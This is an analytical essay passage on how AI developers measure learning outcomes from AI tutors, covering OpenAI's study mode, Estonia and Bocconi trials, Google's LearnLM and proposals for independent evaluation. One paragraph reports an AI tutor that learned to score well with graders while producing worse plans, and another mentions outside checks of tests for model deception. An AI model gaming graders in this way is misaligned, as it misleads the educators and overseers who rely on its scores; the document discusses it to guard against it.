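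The company didn't say how it would know whether the changes had worked, though it was already counting users. On the same day, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the product was about to reach 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version, it said that models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. But people can keep their agency and still lose a skill. If a student decides to let ChatGPT do every calculation, doing them respects the student's choice but gives the student less practice.

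Anthropic addresses reliance more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses the text in training. It says Claude should not try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should respond differently if they have said they want to improve.

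This rule is sensible for a single conversation but hard to apply to a slow loss of skill that people haven't noticed. Anthropic could check whether it works by testing some regular users without Claude, showing them their results, and asking whether they still endorse how they use Claude.

OpenAI's most specific promise about improving users' thinking is to teenagers. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covers a panel discussion about ChatGPT for Teens, a version launched in August 2026 that is meant to help teenagers think critically and understand things more deeply. A trial could measure both outcomes.

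Elsewhere, OpenAI treats light use as a problem. It says that one in three college-aged Americans use ChatGPT regularly but that few use it to its full potential, and it wants teachers to help by building AI into coursework. This is consistent with the August 2025 post, since people can use a tool better without using it for longer. But students who learn to automate a market analysis may also do less of the analysis themselves, so a company that wants both fuller use and better thinking has to measure the two separately.

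### The trial of study mode

In 2025, OpenAI introduced study mode, which is ChatGPT with additional standing instructions. The company wrote these instructions with teachers, scientists and education specialists. The instructions direct the model to guide students through a problem, check their understanding and give them practice.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI-written overviews switched off. The other two groups each used two versions of study mode, one for each subject. All students took quizzes beforehand so the researchers could adjust for what they already knew. The study sessions were nominally 40 minutes.

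In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. That is a relative figure, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the study mode group would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, students with study mode also scored higher, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

OpenAI was right to report intention-to-treat effects and to publish the disappointing result alongside the good one. Web search was also a fair comparison. OpenAI notes that technical problems reduced the time some students spent with study mode. This may explain part of the neuroscience result, but students also have technical problems at home.

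The two results may conflict less than they appear to. If 300 students were divided evenly among the groups, a comparison of the 200 with study mode to the 100 without it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.34 SD or more. Adjusting for the earlier quizzes might lower that threshold to 0.25 SD. Study mode could therefore have had a modest benefit in both subjects, with chance making it look larger in one and smaller in the other.

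The trial can't show that study mode's teaching style caused the gain, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI says the early results give it confidence that this style can improve learning. But at Middlebury College, students with access to ordinary AI tools also did better than students with web search. A fourth group with ordinary ChatGPT would have tested whether study mode's special instructions added any benefit.

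OpenAI also acknowledges that what matters is whether the gains last. The exams came after the study sessions, and the company describes no later test. In March 2026 it was still analysing the data.

### A new set of measures

OpenAI concluded from this trial that exam scores weren't enough. A test at the end of a short study can't show how a student's habits change over months, or whether students recall more but become less persistent or less creative at solving problems. OpenAI worked with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative to develop the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which has five parts.

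| Part | What it does | What it provides evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Change the model's default behaviour to fit a teaching approach | Nothing by itself; it sets up what the other parts measure |
| Interaction classifiers | Find "learning moments" in conversations and label features such as engagement and error correction | The conversation |
| Quality graders | Score whether students achieved their aim and whether the exchange followed good teaching principles | The conversation |
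| Longitudinal graders | Track how the same student's conversations change over time | The student's habits while using ChatGPT |
| Cognitive measures | Give students established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after access | The student |

OpenAI's longitudinal graders follow the same student and look for changes in persistence, planning and the variety of ways the student engages with the material. They could fill a gap left by Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, which examined each conversation separately.

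Only the last part directly tests what students can do, although schools can add exam scores, attendance or classroom observations. With exam scores, the suite could provide the link that Fan found missing between people's conversations and their later unaided results.

OpenAI plans to deliver the cognitive tests through ChatGPT. That is cheap and convenient, but students who stop using ChatGPT may also stop taking the tests, and those who take them at home will be unsupervised. An exam in a subject the students have been studying is more likely to show an effect within a few months than a general test of critical thinking.

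OpenAI also wants to use the suite to improve its models. This could lead to better teaching, but it creates the risk that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz demonstrated, in which a tutor learned to score well with plans that teachers thought were worse. The quality graders are the most exposed to this risk because they reward exchanges that look like good teaching. OpenAI could reduce it by keeping some exams out of training and checking whether results on them improve along with the graders' scores.

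The company says that no single measure will be right for everyone and that educators should decide on the trade-offs. A school might accept slightly slower progress through the syllabus if its students become more persistent. The school can only make that choice if it sees all the results, including any that got worse.

### Estonia's 20,000 students

OpenAI is testing the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 in a national programme called AI Leap. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, the programme consists of a learning app, training for teachers and a study of how well the app and training work. AI Leap developed the app with OpenAI and researchers at Tartu, and students at all 154 upper secondary schools began to get access in late January 2026.

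GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the state and the private sector each pay half the programme's costs. The programme started with upper secondary schools because their flexible curriculum makes it easier to try things and change them quickly. The team was still developing its measures while schools were introducing the app. Researchers have no true baseline for any measure added after students had started using it, but they could still compare randomly chosen groups at the end.

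OpenAI says a randomized trial is under way but doesn't explain what it randomizes. If every school has the app, the trial may have to compare different versions, starting dates or kinds of guidance. Any of these could be useful, but comparing two groups that both use the app can't show what would have happened without it.

The number of students also makes the trial sound more precise than it may be. If researchers could assign 20,000 students individually to two equal groups, they could reliably detect a difference of 0.04 SD. If they had to assign whole schools, classmates' similarity would matter. With about 130 students per school, and a tenth of the variation in scores lying between schools, the calculation is:

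effective number of students = 20,000 / (1 + 129 × 0.1) ≈ 1,440

They could then reliably detect differences of about 0.15 SD or more. It would still be a good trial, and earlier exam results would make it more precise, but it might miss a small loss that built up over several years.

Even if OpenAI validates its measure, that won't show that ChatGPT helps students learn. Suppose that students whose conversations show high persistence average 72 on an exam, and an equal number with low persistence average 60. The persistence score is a useful predictor, but the whole group averages only 66. If similar students without ChatGPT average 70, the assistant has lowered the group's average by four points. OpenAI therefore also needs to report how students who use ChatGPT compare with similar students who don't.

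In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) committed to publishing the Estonian findings. At the start of the new school year, researchers from Tartu presented their study to other researchers and teachers at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI called research on AI and learning "early and mixed" in its account of the meeting, *A consequential moment for AI and education*, and said that some questions might take years to answer well. An OpenAI report on education published in November still contained no learning results from Estonia.

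That report includes opinions of the app. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, compares them with the original surveys. The app received an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who would enthusiastically recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic, was −27.5. The app may need improvement, but people may also dislike an app that makes students do the work. They may give a higher rating to one that finishes homework for them, so the learning results matter more than the ratings.

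### Better coursework at Bocconi

In August 2026 OpenAI published results from a larger trial with Bocconi University in Italy. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes how more than 1,000 first-year students wrote marketing recommendations for the university's merchandise shop. The researchers randomly assigned class sessions to one of four conditions:

- access to ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model
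- an exercise in causal reasoning, which taught students to explain why a solution might or might not work
- both
- neither

Trained human graders marked the recommendations on a five-point scale. Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher. Their work contained more ideas, followed a clearer logic and was more like recommendations that three experts had written. The reasoning exercise didn't raise students' marks, but those who did it explained more clearly when their ideas might fail. Their ideas also differed more from other students', according to an automated text analysis. Students who had both ChatGPT and the exercise showed both kinds of benefit.

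OpenAI describes the first result as helping students "close an expertise gap". ChatGPT closed the gap between the students' work and the experts' work, but the trial doesn't show whether the students' own knowledge caught up. The graders marked work the students produced with ChatGPT, and OpenAI describes no later test without it. The Turkish pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 were also well ahead of their classmates on work they did with it, but they lost that lead when they sat an exam alone.

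OpenAI also says that students weren't simply handing over the assignment, because they had to decide what to ask and what to keep. But a student who pastes in the question and submits the reply also makes both decisions, so this doesn't rule out handing over the assignment. Records of what the students asked would be better evidence.

This is a good trial for people who want to measure the person and the tool together. It had a realistic task and human graders, and it showed that a marking scheme can miss originality. OpenAI concludes that when AI can help students write polished answers, teachers learn less from a final answer about what the student understands.

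A second assignment would have made the trial more informative. If all the students had written recommendations for a different shop a week later, without ChatGPT, the researchers could have compared about 500 who had used it the first time with about 500 who hadn't. Groups of that size are enough to detect a difference of about 0.18 SD if students are assigned individually, though assigning whole classes makes the comparison less precise. The second assignment would also have shown whether the benefits of the reasoning exercise lasted.

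### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google tested LearnLM, a version of its AI adapted for teaching, with Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform. In a 2025 trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, human tutors chatted with some pupils who had made mistakes. For others, LearnLM drafted the messages and a tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with at most a tiny edit.

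Pupils tutored with LearnLM's drafts solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone. This is a better test than another problem of the same kind, because pupils had to apply what they had learned to new material. The comparison is also demanding, since most pupils don't have a personal tutor. But Google and Eedi called the trial exploratory, and with so few pupils the true difference could be much smaller. The result also applies to an AI with a tutor checking everything it wrote, which is more protection than a pupil has when using a chatbot at home.

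In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people about occasions when they had used AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Many also felt that their tasks took less effort with AI.

The survey shows how work with AI feels, which helps in choosing what to test. It can't show whether anyone reasoned worse, because people may put in less effort when a task is easy or when they have good reason to trust the tool. The experiment by Zhi and Lee also suggests that people aren't always aware of how well they are thinking.

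Microsoft (2025) has also published a report on AI and learning outcomes. It reviews other researchers' findings and gives teachers advice, but it is not a trial of Microsoft's own products. It points out that AI models first proved useful for raising productivity in industry, and that teachers have different priorities, such as developing students' critical thinking.

Anthropic has published studies of what people ask Claude to do, but its strongest evidence on skill is a small trial by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers given AI learned less than those without it. Anthropic sells a coding assistant and had little commercial reason to publicise that result, so developers do sometimes publish research that is unflattering to their products.

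| Study | Measure | Design | Tested without AI? | Delay | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, study mode | Exam scores | Randomized, over 300 students | Apparently | Exam after studying, no later test | OpenAI | Microeconomics about 15% higher; neuroscience unclear |
| OpenAI, Bocconi | Marks for a business assignment | Randomized by class session, over 1,000 students | Not after using ChatGPT | None | Bocconi and OpenAI | Almost one point higher out of five |
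| OpenAI, Estonia | Conversations and cognitive tests | Trial under way, nearly 20,000 students | Not specified | Several months | Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI | No learning results by November 2026 |
| Google, LearnLM | Problems solved on the next topic | Randomized, 165 pupils | Yes | Until the next topic | Google and Eedi | 66.2%, compared with 60.7% with human tutors |
| Microsoft, survey | Reported effort and critical thinking | Survey of 319 workers | No | None | Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon | More trust in AI, less reported critical thinking |
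| Anthropic, coding | Quiz on a new code library | Randomized, 52 programmers | Yes | After the tasks | Anthropic | 50%, compared with 67% without AI |

None of the completed studies in the table tested people months later. They also measured different things, so nobody can use them to rank the companies' products. Comparing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would require a single trial that included all three.

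### Counting students and prompts

OpenAI's regular publications on education contain many more figures about use. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) estimates that people use ChatGPT to test what they know in as many as 70 million conversations a week, for example by asking for practice questions or checking for misconceptions. In the United States, messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week during the school year and number more than 180 million a week in summer.

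The 70 million conversations are the most encouraging of these figures, because trying to recall something usually helps people remember it. But a count can't show whether people tried the questions before asking for the answers. In the full report, OpenAI writes that learning "has become continuous" because explanations, feedback and practice are always available. The figures show that help is available all the time and that many people ask for it, but they don't measure how much people learn.

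OpenAI's May 2026 update on its work with governments had the same weakness. It listed what OpenAI called "concrete signals of positive impact". In Jordan, more than a million students had used an AI education assistant. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators had sent 1.5 million prompts in a month (about 34 each), and nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT useful for work. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey said they were more productive and saved around five hours a week.

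Saving time benefits teachers, although people's own estimates of how much they save are rough. According to Park, Estonian teachers estimated that they saved an average of only 1.8 hours a week. Figures for time saved don't measure what happened to the students, and it would matter a good deal whether the teachers spent that time on teaching.

By November OpenAI itself was distinguishing adoption from learning. Its *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*, which argues that teachers become more important as AI improves, announced a report for governments. According to Park, the report acknowledges that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning. It also advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto. By that standard, the figures from Jordan, Kazakhstan and Slovakia show only that people adopted the tools and liked them,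 and governments should ask for evidence of learning before they expand the programmes.

The report draws on a survey by ThinkYoung, a think tank, of 5,000 students aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. It found that 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had received guidance on how to do so. In ThinkYoung's own report, 36% of students without a teacher's guidance had AI do the assignment for them, compared with 18% of those with guidance. Guidance may well help, but schools that provide it may also set different work or have keener students. A company could test whether guidance helps by giving the training first to a randomly chosen half of its partner schools.

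### Who should do the measuring

*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a post on Durham University's generative AI blog, argues against leaving the measurement of learning to the company selling the product. It notes that OpenAI's trial of study mode had mixed results and that OpenAI then announced a new way to measure learning. The writer, who admits to being perhaps "a bit of a cynic", questions the validity of a measure that a company has to invent to show that its product works.

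The suspicion is reasonable, but the suite includes tests that other people developed, and OpenAI is right that one exam can miss a loss of persistence. A bigger worry is that a company with many measures can choose which to publicise. Suppose a company tests 12 abilities in each of two subjects, and its product affects none of them. If the 24 results are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. A press release about only that result would mislead readers, even if it reported the result accurately.

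Developers still have good reasons to be involved. They have the conversation records, and only they can randomly assign some users a model that offers hints and others a model that offers answers. They also know when the model changes, while an outside researcher working without them may spend a year testing a version that has already been replaced.

Most current arrangements are partnerships. SCALE, which is developing the suite with OpenAI, also produced the review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues that found no consistent benefit from students' use of AI. Working with a company hasn't stopped SCALE from publishing unwelcome conclusions about AI in general. The University of Tartu helped build Estonia's app and is helping to evaluate it. Its researchers understand the app better than outsiders would, but they may hope it succeeds.

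In Estonia, AI Leap's foundation commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, whose team included experts from outside the university. Between January and June 2026, the team identified 12 risks, including that school assessment could become less reliable and that the app might not support the goals of Estonian education well enough. They recommended judging the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' wider development and teachers' professionalism. The assessment didn't measure whether any of these problems had occurred, but it gives the evaluators a standard that the supplier didn't choose.

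Developers have begun to let outsiders in for another purpose, to examine the safety of their models. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would do this from inside the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

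A similar team could check OpenAI's learning measures. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. Access alone isn't enough, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Outsiders would still need to test students without the assistant.

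### How companies and outsiders could share the work

In a fair trial, the developer could do only the jobs that no one else can, which are supplying the versions of its assistant, keeping each one stable for as long as possible and recording any changes. An outside group would choose the main outcome, assign people at random, run the tests and analyse the results.

Before the trial starts, the researchers would preregister it by publicly recording which groups they will compare, which result matters most, when they will measure it and how they will handle people who drop out. In the example with 24 results, the company could still report the one that improved, but readers would see that the researchers had planned to judge the product by a different result. If a company abandons a study, as Meta did with Project Mercury, preregistration also leaves a public record that the study was planned.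 Researchers should still be able to look for unexpected effects, provided they say which ones they hadn't planned to test.

The next step is to keep the data out of any one party's control. The company could give each student a code number and send the labels for that student's conversations to a university or a national statistics office. Schools would send exam scores there under the same codes. Researchers could link the two without learning anyone's name. The company would receive only group results, not exam papers or individual scores, so it couldn't train its model on the exam or quietly drop the students who did badly.

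The outside researchers would also have to check the labels, because a company's own classifier produced them. With students' consent, they could read and label a random sample of conversations. Conversations can identify people even without names, so the researchers should do this work on secure computers.

The researchers need a right to publish. A contract could give the company 30 days to point out factual errors and request the removal of personal data or trade secrets, with an outside arbitrator to settle disagreements. The researchers would then publish whatever they had found, and the company could publish its own interpretation on the same day. The company should also pay for the trial in advance, ideally through a fund that chooses the researchers, so that a bad result can't cost the researchers the rest of their funding.

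Developers can object that independent trials are slow, and that a model may be out of date before the results appear. They could keep using quick internal tests for everyday changes and reserve independent trials for major changes and for public claims about learning. A company that advertises a tutor as improving critical thinking will still be making that claim after it replaces the current model, so it can wait for a trial to test it.

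A company might not volunteer for a trial it can't stop, but a government can require one when it buys the product. Estonia, Greece and Kazakhstan are negotiating for whole school systems, so they have more bargaining power than a single university. A ministry could pay for the first year on condition that independent researchers test students working without the assistant, and renew the contract only after the researchers publish their results. OpenAI would find this hard to refuse, since it has advised governments to insist on evaluations that suppliers can't veto.
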